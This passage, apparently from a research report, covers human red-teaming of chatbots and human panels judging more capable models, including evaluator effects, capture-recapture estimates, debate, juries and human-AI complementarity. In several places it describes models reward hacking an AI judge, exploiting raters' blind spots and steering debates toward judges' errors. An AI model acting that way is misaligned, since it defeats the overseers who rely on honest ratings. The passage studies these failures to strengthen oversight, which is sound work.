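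Recognising a failure can take specialist knowledge. Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, point out that an annotator who can program can tell whether a piece of code would work, but may believe an invented claim about an unfamiliar country. They also tested eight automated evaluators, which many researchers use in place of human readers, on 1,040 chatbot responses. All eight evaluators judged 918 responses to be failed attacks and ten to be successful ones. They disagreed with each other on the other 112, which included 39 of the 48 responses that a human annotator had counted as successful attacks.

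Most of the responses that at least one person judged to be failures were therefore disputed. Some of the disputes were about definitions, since some evaluators count anything short of a refusal as a successful attack and others require output that could plausibly cause harm. A developer should choose a definition before the search begins.

### What red-teaming data show about people

The largest early source is *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022), from the AI company Anthropic. In the study, 324 US crowdworkers made 38,961 attempts to get chatbots to say harmful things. The chatbots were far weaker than today's, so the success rates are mainly of historical interest, but the differences between people are still informative.

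About 50 people made about 80% of the attempts, and some people were much more effective than others. The researchers measured effectiveness with an AI model that scored how harmful the chatbot's responses were. They trained this model on crowdworkers' own judgments of which of two responses was more harmful, so it may have given low scores to harms that most crowdworkers didn't recognise.

These results show differences in level, but not whether people found different failures. Many attempts don't guarantee variety. Some crowdworkers, who earned a fixed sum for every five conversations, reused one template with small changes. Anthropic's staff found kinds of failure that don't appear in the data, and none of the attempts tested the models' ability to write code.

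People also disagreed about what counted as success. Three reviewers reread 1,000 of the conversations and rated each attempt from 0 to 4. Agreement among the reviewers and the original red-teamer, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was only 0.32. It rose to 0.49 when the researchers converted the ratings to yes or no. A person's count of successes therefore partly reflects their own standards.

*STAR* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2024) comes closer to separating the two skills. At Google, 225 red-teamers held 8,360 conversations with a chatbot, with instructions to make it break a particular rule in each one. When the aim was to elicit hate speech or stereotypes about a demographic group, the researchers assigned half the attacks to members of that group and half to outsiders.

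Group membership made no clear difference to provoking failures. Members got the chatbot to break the intended rule in 26% of conversations and outsiders in 29%, a gap that could easily be chance. Membership made more difference to recognising failures. Members who read the conversations judged that the chatbot had broken the hate-speech rule 50% of the time, compared with 41% for outsiders. For stereotypes the figures were 44% and 41%, not a significant difference. The paper's text and tables disagree about the combined figure for outsiders.

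Among the readers, members seemed to object more often to indirect references and "positive" stereotypes, and outsiders to cases where the chatbot didn't challenge a user's prejudiced remark. Some of this may reflect different standards, and only 17% of the conversations had readers from both groups. Members and outsiders provoked failures at similar rates, but the researchers didn't compare what each group found, so the failures may have differed. As with the DIVE images, a developer would do better to test individuals than to rely on their group.

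A whole team can also search in the wrong places. Weidinger and colleagues compared the topics of conversations from three red-teaming projects with those of conversations that ordinary users had flagged as undesirable. Advice and recommendations accounted for 954 of the 3,165 user-flagged conversations (30%), but only 88 of the 11,626 from red-teaming (under 1%). This shows that thousands of attempts can leave a common use of the system almost untested. The gap doesn't measure missed harms, however, because users also flagged things that red-teamers weren't looking for, such as refusals.

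Computer security provides a more direct comparison of what individuals find. In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (2025), security professionals searched the same real network and found 49 distinct flaws between them. Each person found between three and 13, so even the best found only about a quarter. Most participants found the same two flaws, but most of the others were each found by only one or two people.

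These were flaws in a network, not failures of an AI system. In a large network, people may also find different flaws just because they start in different places. A study would need to have the same people search a second network to show that the differences are stable.

Counts of successful attacks can't replace a list of distinct failures. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes a public competition in which a few skilled participants disproportionately influenced the results. Successes rose roughly in line with attempts. But one method can succeed many times, so the increase doesn't show that people kept finding new failures.

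### The evaluator effect

Usability researchers, who look for features that make software hard to use, have studied for decades how people differ in the problems they find. In their work too, a user has to run into a problem and an evaluator has to notice it.

In *The evaluator effect in usability studies*, Jacobsen, Hertzum and John isolated the second step by giving four evaluators the same four videotaped test sessions. Together the evaluators reported 93 problems. Of these, 20% were reported by all four evaluators, and 46% were each reported by only one. Everyone had watched the same users, so the differences came from what each evaluator noticed or was willing to call a problem.

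Hertzum and Jacobsen reviewed eleven studies in *The evaluator effect* (2003). Average agreement between two evaluators of the same system ranged from 5% to 65%. Experienced evaluators differed in what they found, as novices did, and the differences included severe problems as well as cosmetic ones. According to MeasuringU's *Is What You See What You Get?*, agreement averages about 17% when researchers control little about how evaluators work, as is the case for a red team with open-ended instructions.

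A problem that only one evaluator reports may not be real. Hertzum and Jacobsen attribute some of the low agreement between evaluators to vague criteria that let them report almost anything as a problem. Their simplest remedy is to use several evaluators, but a red team also needs a clear definition of failure and someone to check the reports.

### The discovery curve

Nielsen and Landauer (1993), in *A Mathematical Model of the Finding of Usability Problems*, proposed a formula for how many problems a group will find:

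problems found by n people = N × [1 − (1 − p)ⁿ]

Here N is the total number of problems and p is the chance that an average person finds an average problem. Each person misses a share 1 − p of the problems, so if n people work independently, the share that none of them finds is (1 − p)ⁿ. The formula fitted data from 11 user interfaces well, with an average p of 0.31. At that rate, five people find 84% of the problems and 15 find over 99%.

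This is too optimistic when some failures are much harder to find than others. Suppose each person has a 60% chance of finding each failure in one half of the total, and a 2% chance for each failure in the other half. The average is still 31%, but the results are very different:

| People | Found if every failure has p = 0.31 | Found if half have p = 0.60 and half have p = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31% | 31% |
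| 5 | 84% | 54% |
| 15 | Over 99% | 63% |

The easy failures raise the average chance of finding a failure, but finding them again adds nothing. After five people have looked, nearly all new finds have to come from the harder half of the failures. If n people each independently have a chance p of finding a failure, the chance that they all miss it is (1 − p)ⁿ. This is a convex function of p, so the average chance that everyone misses a failure is at least as high as the chance calculated from the average p.

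A p measured on one group of people would also give a poor forecast for a group with different expertise. For a telephone banking system in Nielsen and Landauer's data, non-specialists found 22% of the known problems on average, usability specialists found 41%, and usability specialists who also knew that kind of interface found 60%.

Specialities matter even among people who find equally many failures. If 30% of a chatbot's failures occur only in Hindi and nobody on the team speaks it, the team will never find more than 70% of the failures, however many more people who don't speak Hindi join. The total found will level off as they join, just as it would if the search were nearly complete.

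### Estimating what nobody has found

Biologists estimate the size of an animal population by catching and marking some animals, releasing them, and counting the marked ones in a second catch. This method, called capture–recapture, also works with two independent red teams.

Suppose the first team finds 20 failures and the second finds 15, with six in common. The second team found six of the first team's 20, or 30%. If it also found 30% of all the failures, its 15 imply a total of 50:

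estimated total = 20 × 15 / 6 = 50

Together the teams found 20 + 15 − 6 = 29 distinct failures, which leaves 21 unseen. Nielsen and Landauer's formula for two finders treats the teams as equally productive and gives almost the same total, 51.

The estimate is imprecise because the overlap is small. If there really are 50 failures, the overlap could easily be four or eight, which would change the estimate to 75 or 38. In Nielsen and Landauer's data, the standard deviation of their estimates was 21% of the total with four people and 9% with six.

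Differences between teams and between failures can do more damage than chance. Each row of the table would be expected to produce the same counts of 20, 15 and six:

| Situation | True total | Still unseen |
|---|---|---|
| Both teams are equally likely to find any failure as any other | 50 | 21 |
| Each team has a speciality | 32 | 3 |
| Five failures are easy for everyone | 155 | 126 |

In the second row, there are 16 medical failures and 16 privacy failures. The first team finds all 16 medical failures and four of the privacy ones, and the second finds three medical and 12 privacy ones. The teams find few of the same failures because they are good at different things, so the estimate of 50 is too high.

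In the third row, both teams find the five easy failures. Of the other 150, the first team finds 15 and the second finds ten, with an expected overlap of one. The easy failures account for most of the overlap, so the estimate of 50 is far too low. An estimate like this will also be too low if the teams share notes, or if their members have the same training and search in the same places.

Estimating each type of failure separately can correct for known specialities. In the second row, the medical estimate is 16 × 3 / 3 = 16 and the privacy estimate is 4 × 12 / 3 = 16, which gives the right total of 32. Correcting for easy failures is harder. Without the easy failures, the estimate in the third row is 15 × 10 / 1 = 150, but one more match would halve it and no matches would make it infinite. The developer also can't tell from two teams alone which failures are easy. A third and fourth team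 help, because a failure that all of them find was probably easy.

### Running the search

A developer can build these points into the search from the start:

1. Choose people for coverage, as with raters, and have them search independently. Pay them for their time, since a fee per conversation rewards repetition.
2. Give some people an open brief and others a particular use, user group or harm. Include ordinary uses of the system.
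3. Record who provoked each failure, who recognised it, its type and severity, and the time spent. Keep the conversations in which the red-teamer saw nothing wrong, and have someone with different knowledge read a sample of them.
4. Match the reports, then count how many people found each failure. Only after that should the red-teamers see one another's findings and build on them.

The brief in step 2 affects the result. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods and then ran 22,500 simulated attacks with different instructions. Very general and very specific descriptions of the harm both led to more successful attacks than moderately specific ones. The attackers were AI models, and a higher success rate need not mean more distinct failures, so this is only a weak guide for instructing people.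 It is still a good reason to vary the briefs and publish them with the results.

Descriptions of the same failure need to be matched, because counting them as separate failures makes the overlap look smaller than it is and the estimate of failures still to be found too high. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) suggests counting a failure as new if the fixes for earlier ones wouldn't prevent it.

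The chance of meeting an undiscovered failure matters more to users than the number of such failures. *An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect* (Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas, 2026) estimates this chance as s/n, where n is the number of reports from test users and s is the number of defects reported exactly once. Despite the title, s/n is an upper bound only on average. In one of the paper's simulations, with 25 reports and 20 equally common defects, s/n was at least as high as the true chance in only 53% of runs.

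The estimate also requires reports from people who use the system as the public would, but red-teamers deliberately look for rare failures. So in a red team's log, s/n is only a rough guide to how often further reports will describe new failures. For the two teams, 23 of the 35 reports (66%) describe a failure that only one team found, which is a reason to continue testing.

Li and colleagues provide a stricter stopping rule for tests on ordinary use. After each session, the developer calculates an upper limit on the chance that the next one will contain a new kind of failure, and stops testing when the limit is low enough. The calculation allows for repeated checks, which would otherwise give the developer many chances to stop on a lucky result. On real coding sessions, the limit took an average of 3,045 sessions to fall below 10%, partly because new kinds of failure kept turning up. The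 rule treats trivial and catastrophic failures alike, so it can't replace a search for rare, severe ones.

A simpler rule for red-teaming is to stop when newcomers have reported 30 failures in a row that were all already known. If 10% of their reports were still new, there would be only about a 4% chance that any given 30 reports included no new failures. The 30 reports should come from several people with different knowledge, since one person may report many similar failures. The developer should set the rule in advance and restart the count after any new failure. If the new failure is severe, more people should search the same area.

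The newcomers are necessary because a team whose reports increasingly overlap may have few failures left to find, or its members may think alike. Suppose nine of the original team's last ten reports were already in the log, but only four of the newcomers' first ten were. The original team is then unlikely to find many of the remaining failures, so the developer should spend the rest of the budget on people more like the newcomers.

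## Human panels as judges of more capable models

Unlike red-teaming, which searches a fixed model for failures, training changes the model in response to its ratings, and it does least to remove the flaws that raters overlook. This problem gets worse when the model knows more than its raters. Scalable oversight is researchers' term for methods of supervising AI systems whose work people can't easily check unaided.

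### The weakest type of flaw

Under the any-flag rule, two raters like A would catch 99% of anatomy flaws and 51% of lighting flaws, an average of 75%. A and B together catch 93% of each type. (Both calculations assume independent errors within each type.)

Suppose that in training, a picture earns points for looking striking and loses one point if either rater in a pair flags it. Dramatic but impossible lighting adds half a point by making a picture more striking. Each pair wrongly flags 19% of pictures without flaws, so the average extra penalty for a flaw is the pair's hit rate minus 0.19.

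| Raters | Type of flaw | Caught | Extra penalty | Net effect if the flaw earns 0.5 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two like A | Anatomy | 99% | 0.80 | −0.30 |
| Two like A | Lighting | 51% | 0.32 | +0.18 |
| A and B | Either | 93% | 0.74 | −0.24 |

The lighting flaw brings a net gain with the first pair, so training makes it more common. A developer who knew only the pair's average would not expect this, because they would calculate an extra penalty of 0.56 and conclude that no flaw worth half a point could bring a net gain. As the lighting flaw replaces anatomy flaws, the pair's overall catch rate falls from 75% towards 51%. When choosing raters for training, the developer should therefore look first at the pool's lowest hit rate on any serious type of flaw, and then at the average.

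A flaw that brings no advantage tends to become rarer even if raters are bad at spotting it, because any penalty works against it. The dangerous flaws are those that make an output more appealing or save effort, such as a confident guess where the honest answer is "I don't know". The pool of raters may also be even worse at catching some type of flaw that nobody has thought to test.

In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) make a similar argument about AI systems that do safety research. They expect the errors that remain after training on human feedback to be mostly those that reviewers are least likely to catch. Models trained on human approval have become more convincing without becoming more correct. Models trained on users' reactions can also learn to single out the most susceptible users. AI judges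 have the same weakness as human ones. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) describes models exploiting judges that have no reference answer to compare with.

### One low score among five

Averaging ratings weakens the penalty for a flaw that only one person sees. Suppose five clinicians score medical summaries from 1 to 10. All five give a plain, correct summary an 8. A second summary is better written but has a wrong dose. Four clinicians give it a 10, and the fifth, who notices the dose, gives it a 2. Compared with the first summary, the fifth clinician's six-point drop lowers the average by only 1.2, while the other four scores raise it by 1.6. The second summary therefore averages 8.4, and training favours it despite the wrong dose.

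Adding raters makes an averaged penalty steadier but not larger. If each rater has a 20% chance of noticing the dose, the expected penalty is 20% of the full amount whether the developer averages one score or a hundred. Under the any-flag rule, five such raters would impose the full penalty 67% of the time if their errors were independent. With a 5% false-alarm rate each, they would also penalize 23% of sound summaries, but the gap in expected penalty between flawed and sound summaries would still be about three times as large as with averaging.

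Serious flaws are better handled separately from the average score. Once an adjudicator confirms that the dose is wrong, the summary can score no higher than 2, however well it reads. This check matters more in training than in ordinary evaluation, because the model learns to avoid prescribing unusual but correct doses if raters keep flagging them and nobody reviews the flags.

### Debate

All of this assumes that at least one rater can see the flaw. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate for cases where there may be no such rater. Two equally capable AI systems argue for opposing answers to a question over several rounds, each attacking the other's case. A person or a weaker AI model then decides which answer is right, and training rewards the winner. The hope is that it is harder to lie convincingly than to refute a lie.

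With ordinary ratings, someone has to notice an error such as a wrong dose, but in a debate the opposing AI can point it out, and the judge only has to recognise it. Raters Q and R, for example, missed three wrong doses but wrote down the correct figures after P highlighted them. A test for debate judges should therefore measure how well they assess objections, including false ones. A rater's detection profile from ordinary ratings may not predict this well.

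Debaters can break a complex question into simpler subproblems, so that the judge has to settle only a small part of it. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) is a theoretical paper on such recursive debates. One danger is an argument with a flaw hidden so well that even an honest opponent can't find it. AISI's research agenda *Cognitive Science* reports that earlier experiments with human debaters ran into this problem, and that dishonest debaters could also win by using ambiguous language.

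The evidence that debate helps judges is mixed. Debate has worked best when the debaters could read a text that the judge couldn't see. *Confirmation Bias* (2026) reanalyses earlier work on simpler oversight methods and finds that the results were probably good partly because people knew things the models didn't. That advantage will shrink as models improve. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) cites a 2025 comparison of four oversight games. Debate succeeded most often for a given gap in ability, but every method did worse as the overseen system became stronger.

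Some evidence suggests that debate makes training harder to exploit. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, from Google DeepMind, used mathematics problems with known answers. A model trained directly on an AI judge's scores learned to get high scores without solving the problems correctly, which is known as reward hacking. Training through debate reduced this. The judges were AI models, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen with human judges.

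### People judging AI debates

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports the fullest recent test with people. The study recruited participants online and kept 507 after excluding those who were careless or hurried. They had to choose the true statement from pairs of claims about ten scientific and technological topics, such as supersonic aircraft and nuclear fusion. This is closer to finding errors than to recognising AI output, although nobody had to find an error in a longer piece of work.

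Participants first chose a statement and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. Some then read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, each of which had three turns of up to 100 words. Others had a consultancy, in which one AI argued for one statement, which could be true or false, and the participant could ask it questions. Consultancy is meant to resemble ordinary training on human feedback, where the rater hears only one side. Everyone then chose again.

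| | Debate (92 people) | Consultancy (80 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Right before | 41.3% | 51.3% |
| Right after | 57.6% | 48.8% |
| Changed from wrong to right | 19 people | 16 people |
| Changed from right to wrong | 4 people | 18 people |
| Average confidence before | 58 | 57 |
| Average confidence after | 68 | 73 |

The improvement with debate was statistically significant. Guessing would also have raised the debate group's score, because it started below 50%, but guessers would have abandoned many more than four of 38 right answers. The final gap between debate and consultancy is less certain, at 8.9 percentage points with a standard error of about 7.6, so the case for debate rests on how people changed their minds rather than on the two groups' final scores.

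Debate didn't fully overcome mistaken beliefs. About half of the debate group began with a false general belief about the topic, for instance that nobody had ever built a reliable supersonic aircraft. These participants' accuracy on the specific claims rose from 20.0% to 44.4%, still below the 50% expected by chance. Another group read a debate on one claim, then answered a question about a related one, and were right 58.4% of the time, not significantly better than chance.

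Consultancy made people much more confident but no more accurate. A developer who weighted ratings by confidence would have given more influence to people who had just heard a one-sided case. Confidence was more informative after debates, where keeping only judgements with confidence of at least 75 raised accuracy from 61.3% to 74.0%.

### Voting and discussion

Carro and colleagues also tested panels by forming 72 groups of three from people who had read the same debate separately, then combining each group's answers. The majority was right in 31 groups (43.1%) before the debate and 45 (62.5%) after it. Weighting each vote by confidence raised these numbers only slightly, to 33 (45.8%) and 47 (65.3%). The improvement after the debate was statistically significant with both methods.

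Most of the rise came from the debate rather than the voting. In the three experiments that supplied these people, individuals were right about 48% of the time before the debate and 59% after it. If three people are each right 59% of the time and err independently, their majority will be right about 63% of the time, which is almost exactly what the groups achieved. Voting therefore added about four percentage points after the debate and nothing before it.

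In another experiment, 127 people read a debate and then discussed it in a chat room, in groups of two to four. Their accuracy was 63.0% after the debate and 62.2% after the discussion. During the discussion, six people changed to the right answer and seven changed away from it, but average confidence rose by five points. A developer who wants people to discuss their ratings should record each person's rating beforehand.

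The larger panels in the study used AI judges. The researchers told each judge to hold a true or a false general belief about the topic, and set up panels of three or seven in which one side outnumbered the other by one. Uniform panels used copies of Claude Sonnet 4. Diverse panels drew on five models from three companies, and each judge had a demographic persona. The judges read a debate, then discussed it among themselves.

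| Panel of AI judges | Correct minority members who gave up the right answer | Mistaken minority members who adopted it |
|---|---|---|
| Three, uniform | 25.8% | 17.7% |
| Seven, uniform | 16.5% | 8.6% |
| Three, diverse | 18.7% | 25.8% |
| Seven, diverse | 11.1% | 27.8% |

In uniform panels, minority members switched from correct to incorrect answers more often than from incorrect to correct. In diverse panels, they switched to correct answers more often, although some correct members still switched to incorrect ones. The effect of diversity was statistically clear only with seven judges. Discussion raised the accuracy of diverse panels of seven from 58.3% to 64.3%, while the accuracy of uniform panels of seven fell from 50.9% to 48.1%. Uniform panels of three did worst when they had to reach a consensus. Among those with a correct majority, accuracy fell from 92.6% to 81.9%.

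Both kinds of panel contained a mixture of true and false beliefs, but the "diverse" panels differed from the others in both their underlying models and their personas, so the study can't show which of those two mattered. It also didn't measure whether the judges noticed different flaws. Its results are a reason to protect correct minorities from uniform majorities, but they provide little evidence about combining people who notice different flaws.

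Carro and colleagues also acknowledge that they wrote the statements themselves and did not have experts verify them, and that the debaters argued for assigned positions. In real training, a debater could learn which claims its judges get wrong.

### Steering towards a blind spot

Konstantinos Voudouris, a cognitive scientist at AISI, calls the exploitation of such errors "judge hacking". In a talk, *What Happens When They're Smarter Than Us?*, he argues that debaters can steer an argument towards a judge's blind spots. As a partial remedy, he proposes replacing the single judge with a jury. He adds that juries help when the jurors' errors are fairly uncorrelated, but can amplify a bias that the jurors share. Carro and colleagues write that Voudouris, Witte and Akata (2026) argue on theoretical grounds that diverse juries could reduce the problem in recursive debates.

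Suppose each of five jurors misjudges an ordinary argument 10% of the time, with independent errors. The majority will be wrong less than 1% of the time. But if each juror misjudges an unusual kind of statistical argument 60% of the time, the majority will be wrong about those arguments 68% of the time. A test made up mostly of ordinary arguments would give the jury an excellent score, but a debater trained to win would learn to use the statistical kind. The jury's safety, like that of the pair of raters who miss lighting flaws, therefore depends on the kind of case it judges worst.

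A developer could make the jury safer by adding people who understand such statistics and letting a minority of jurors refer an argument to an adjudicator. Adding more jurors of the same kind would make it less safe. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* draws a related distinction between random and systematic human errors in a mathematical model of debate. The system can overcome random errors by asking enough questions, but it also has to be robust to systematic ones.

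Some systematic errors are probably common to nearly everyone. Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, in *The Cognitive Science of AI Alignment*, give the example of anchoring, in which a number people have just seen skews their estimates. If every juror reads the same suggested figure, all their answers may shift in the same direction. A more varied jury might not help, but showing the figure to only half the jurors would at least reveal the shift.

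An experiment in *Quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments* suggests that combining judgments from several partial views can provide much of the benefit of debate. As the arguing AI became more capable, a fixed AI judge became less accurate after consultancy but stayed about as accurate after debate. However, debate was only slightly more accurate than combining the same judge's verdicts on randomly masked versions of the image. The task was narrow and involved no human judges, so a developer would have to test whether a panel of people who each check part of an output can achieve similar results.

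AISI's agenda treats most of this as open, including whether weighting ratings by confidence, pooling several raters or letting them talk first would improve the trained model. Carro and colleagues measured the accuracy of judgements but didn't train a model on any of them, so their work is only a first step. In *AI alignment is a human problem*, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues list biased judgement, limited attention and limited expertise among the bottlenecks in human supervision, and argue that researchers have examined these judgements remarkably little.

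### Specialists who only rule answers out

Another approach is to ask people only about what they know. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) considers questions that span too many fields for any single expert to answer. For example, a cardiologist may not know what is wrong with a patient but can still rule out heart disease.

Their method needs multiple-choice questions with K possible answers and one specialist for each answer. For each question, the developer picks a specialist at random and asks whether the answer is the one in their field. If the specialist says yes, the developer has the correct answer. If the specialist says no, the developer knows only that one option is wrong. Let q be the share of these "no" questions on which the AI system avoided the option that the specialist ruled out. An estimate of the system's accuracy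 is then

accuracy = (K − 1)q − (K − 2)

The formula follows from how often the system picks an option that the specialist has correctly ruled out. Only a wrong answer can match that option, and it does so with probability 1/(K − 1), because the specialist is equally likely to have ruled out any of the wrong options. The system therefore picks a ruled-out option with probability (1 − accuracy)/(K − 1). This equals 1 − q, and rearranging gives the formula.

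Suppose an AI system chooses among four diagnoses, and specialists rule out one diagnosis in each of 200 cases. The system chose the ruled-out diagnosis in 20 cases, so q, the share of cases in which it avoided that diagnosis, is 0.9. Its estimated accuracy is 3 × 0.9 − 2 = 0.7, or 70%, not 90%.

The standard error of this estimate is about 6.4 percentage points, compared with 3.2 if the developer knew the right diagnosis in all 200 cases. This method would need about 770 cases to reach 3.2. The formula also multiplies any error in q by K − 1, so with four options, an error of one percentage point in q shifts the estimate by three.

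Yin and colleagues tested the method on medical and financial benchmarks. They also used the estimate to guide an automated search for better AI agents, which improved the agents' performance. But the method needs a fixed list of answers that includes the right one, and there is no such list for a summary or a computer program. It also leaves each field to a single specialist, so if the cardiologist has a blind spot, nobody else in the scheme will correct it.

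### When one person can't settle a subtask

Bowkis and colleagues point out that debate and similar oversight methods break a hard task into subtasks and assume that one person can judge each subtask clearly and correctly. They argue that this assumption is wrong for much of the work that matters, because experts will still disagree about some subtasks. One of their examples is how much an experiment on a deliberately misaligned model can help determine whether the next model is secretly pursuing its own goals.

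Breaking up the task can still help, as long as the subtasks are easier to judge than the whole. But small error rates add up. If a conclusion depends on 20 subtasks and one person judges each with 95% accuracy, all 20 judgements will be right only 36% of the time. If three equally accurate people judge each subtask by majority vote, and their errors are independent, the figure rises to 86%, but this takes 60 judgements instead of 20. If the three people always make the same mistakes, it stays at 36%.

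A developer could save money by having two people judge each subtask, then investigating only the subtasks on which they disagree and a random sample of those on which they agree. When experts have a real difference of opinion, the developer should carry that uncertainty into the final conclusion, because forcing a yes or no would make the conclusion look firmer than it is.

Combining the answers is a further problem. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten research papers that each suggest a new model is safe. If all ten rely on the same mistaken theory of how models behave, they provide much less evidence than ten independent studies would. Existing oversight methods have no good way to account for this, so a panel could judge each paper well on its own and still reach the wrong overall conclusion.

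Bowkis and colleagues list careful selection and training of judges, along with structured discussion, as ways to improve human judgement, but consider it too limited for these measures to be enough. This is a fair objection to relying on panels alone, but less of a reason not to improve them, since debate and related methods still end with a person's verdict.

They also suggest experiments that could show how much panels contribute. In one, non-experts judge tasks whose answers experts already know. In another, one team has an AI hide errors in a set of research papers and a second team tries to find them. A developer could run the second experiment with panels of different composition, sort the hidden errors by type, and compare which type each panel misses most.

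## Giving raters AI help without making their errors alike

A developer can also try to strengthen a panel by giving each rater an AI assistant, but then all the raters may miss what the assistant misses. Raters A and B, for example, each catch 60% of flaws and together catch 93%. Suppose an assistant catches 95% of anatomy flaws and 40% of lighting flaws, and both raters adopt its verdicts. Each rater then catches 67.5% of flaws, but the pair together also catches only 67.5%. If each rater instead follows the assistant on a random half of the pictures, each catches about 64% and the pair catches about 84%. In both cases, a developer who checked only individual scores would see an improvement and miss the pair's decline.

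### Where people and models make different mistakes

Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, collected 35,613 judgements from 416 raters on 3,957 items. Many of the tasks were closer to oversight than recognising AI output is, such as deciding whether an AI agent's message was deceptive or whether a household robot should refuse an instruction. In other tasks, raters answered factual or reasoning questions themselves. Three people judged each item without help, and three judged it with each of two kinds of help. The researchers treated the most common of the three answers as the verdict of a human committee.

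Let H be 1 if the human committee is right and 0 if it is wrong, and let A be the same for the AI model. The opportunity, Ω, is the share of items on which the committee's answer would correct the model's. The risk, R, is the share on which it would replace a right answer with a wrong one. An oracle is an imaginary chooser that picks the right answer whenever the committee or the model has it.

Ω = P(H = 1, A = 0)

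R = P(H = 0, A = 1)

oracle accuracy = P(A = 1) + Ω

Without help, the committees were right on 62.5% of items and the model Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 65.3%. The opportunity was 12.7% and the risk 15.5%, so an oracle would be right on 65.3% + 12.7% = 78.0%. If the two sides' errors had been unrelated, the opportunity would have been 0.625 × 0.347, or 21.7%. Their shared mistakes therefore reduced the opportunity by about two fifths.

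People still added more than a second model would have. On the held-out test items, the human committees' errors had a correlation of 0.41 with a model's errors, compared with 0.60 between the errors of Sonnet and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. On one set of robot tasks, the committees correctly refused 48 unsafe instructions that Sonnet accepted, while Sonnet correctly refused only two that the committees accepted. These figures don't show how often people would correct a model in ordinary work, because the researchers chose tasks on which both people and models make mistakes.

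To use the opportunity, a developer needs to know whose answer to take when the two disagree. Shi and colleagues tried 260 combinations of data set, confidence measure and answer sources. Even when they chose the best rule for each combination after seeing the test results, accuracy averaged 0.3 percentage points below that of the better single source. Confidence was too weak a guide to which answer was right. A right answer from Sonnet had higher stated confidence than a wrong one 73% of the time, and agreement within the human committee separated right from wrong answers only 64% of the time (chance is 50%).

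### How help reduced useful corrections

In one kind of help, Sonnet offered up to three candidate answers with short reasons, in random order. In the other, Gemini split the task into smaller questions, suggested answers to those it was confident about, and left the rest to the rater. The table compares each kind of help with the answers its model gave alone.

| Help | Committee accuracy, all items | Items the model got right | Items the model got wrong | Opportunity |
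|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, compared with Sonnet | 62.5% | 76% | 36.7% | 12.7% |
| Candidate answers from Sonnet | 61.7% | 84% | 20.6% | 7.1% |
| None, compared with Gemini | 62.5% | 78% | 36.2% | 13.2% |
| Smaller questions from Gemini | 64.5% | 89% | 21.8% | 8.0% |

Overall accuracy barely changed, but the committees corrected far fewer of the models' errors. An oracle choosing between Sonnet and the committees Sonnet had helped would be right on about 72% of items, down from 78%.

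In one item, a trading agent bought shares after insider tips and told its manager that it had considered the tips. All three unassisted raters correctly judged that the message wasn't deceptive. All three raters who saw Sonnet's candidate answers called it deceptive, even though the right answer was on their list. They were also less confident than the unassisted raters. Across the deception task, when Sonnet's preferred candidate was wrong but another was right, only 11% of those who picked from the list chose the right one.

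Shi and colleagues can't confirm that they assigned people to the conditions at random, so some of the difference could come from who took part. The assistants also lacked web search, which the models had when answering some of the factual questions alone. Help doesn't always reduce corrections. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) showed raters two candidate answers on items where the model was unsure. Accuracy rose by 17.4 percentage points on tasks where the suggestions were right, and by a statistically insignificant 5.3 points where they were wrong.

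### What three pooled raters conceal

The committee figures show how much human errors overlap with a model's, but not how much the members differed from one another. Suppose a committee's majority vote is right on 36% of the model's errors. All three members might be right on the same 36%, and consulting three people would add nothing over consulting one. Or each might be right about 40% of the time, independently of the others. The majority would still be right on 36%, but for 79% of the errors, at least one member would be right. An adjudicator could then correct many more errors than the vote does, although on yes-or-no questions some of the right answers would be guesses.

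Judging by the published averages, help may have made people's errors more alike. On the questions about culture, help raised individual accuracy from 60.2% to 66.9% with candidate answers and to 68.9% with smaller questions. Committees of three improved only from 71.0% to 71.6% and 72.8%, respectively. Pooling answers added 10.8 points without help but only 4.7 and 3.9 points with it, as you would expect if assisted raters more often made the same mistake. But unassisted raters typed their answers in a freer format, which may have made their errors more varied, and the pattern doesn't appear in every data set.

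An analyst could use the individual ratings to count how many of the three raters were right on each item that a model got wrong, with and without help. The correlation between raters' errors would show whether the raters had converged, and the share of their wrong answers that matched the assistant's would show whether the assistant was the likely cause.

The robot-safety data could even show whether particular people noticed particular hazards, because 11 unassisted raters supplied all 1,920 judgements, about 175 each. Shi and colleagues haven't released the ratings, to keep the raters anonymous, so for now only they can check this.

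### Evidence instead of verdicts

In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tested which parts of an assistant's output help raters and which mislead them. Raters checked 1,918 sentences from Gemini's answers to users for errors. A fact-checking model with web search was right on 87.7% of the sentences, and the majority verdict of unassisted raters was right on 80.6%. But on the 280 sentences where the model's confidence was 62% or lower, the raters' majority verdict was right more often than the model (71.3% against 60.5%). Using the raters' verdict for those sentences and the model's for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

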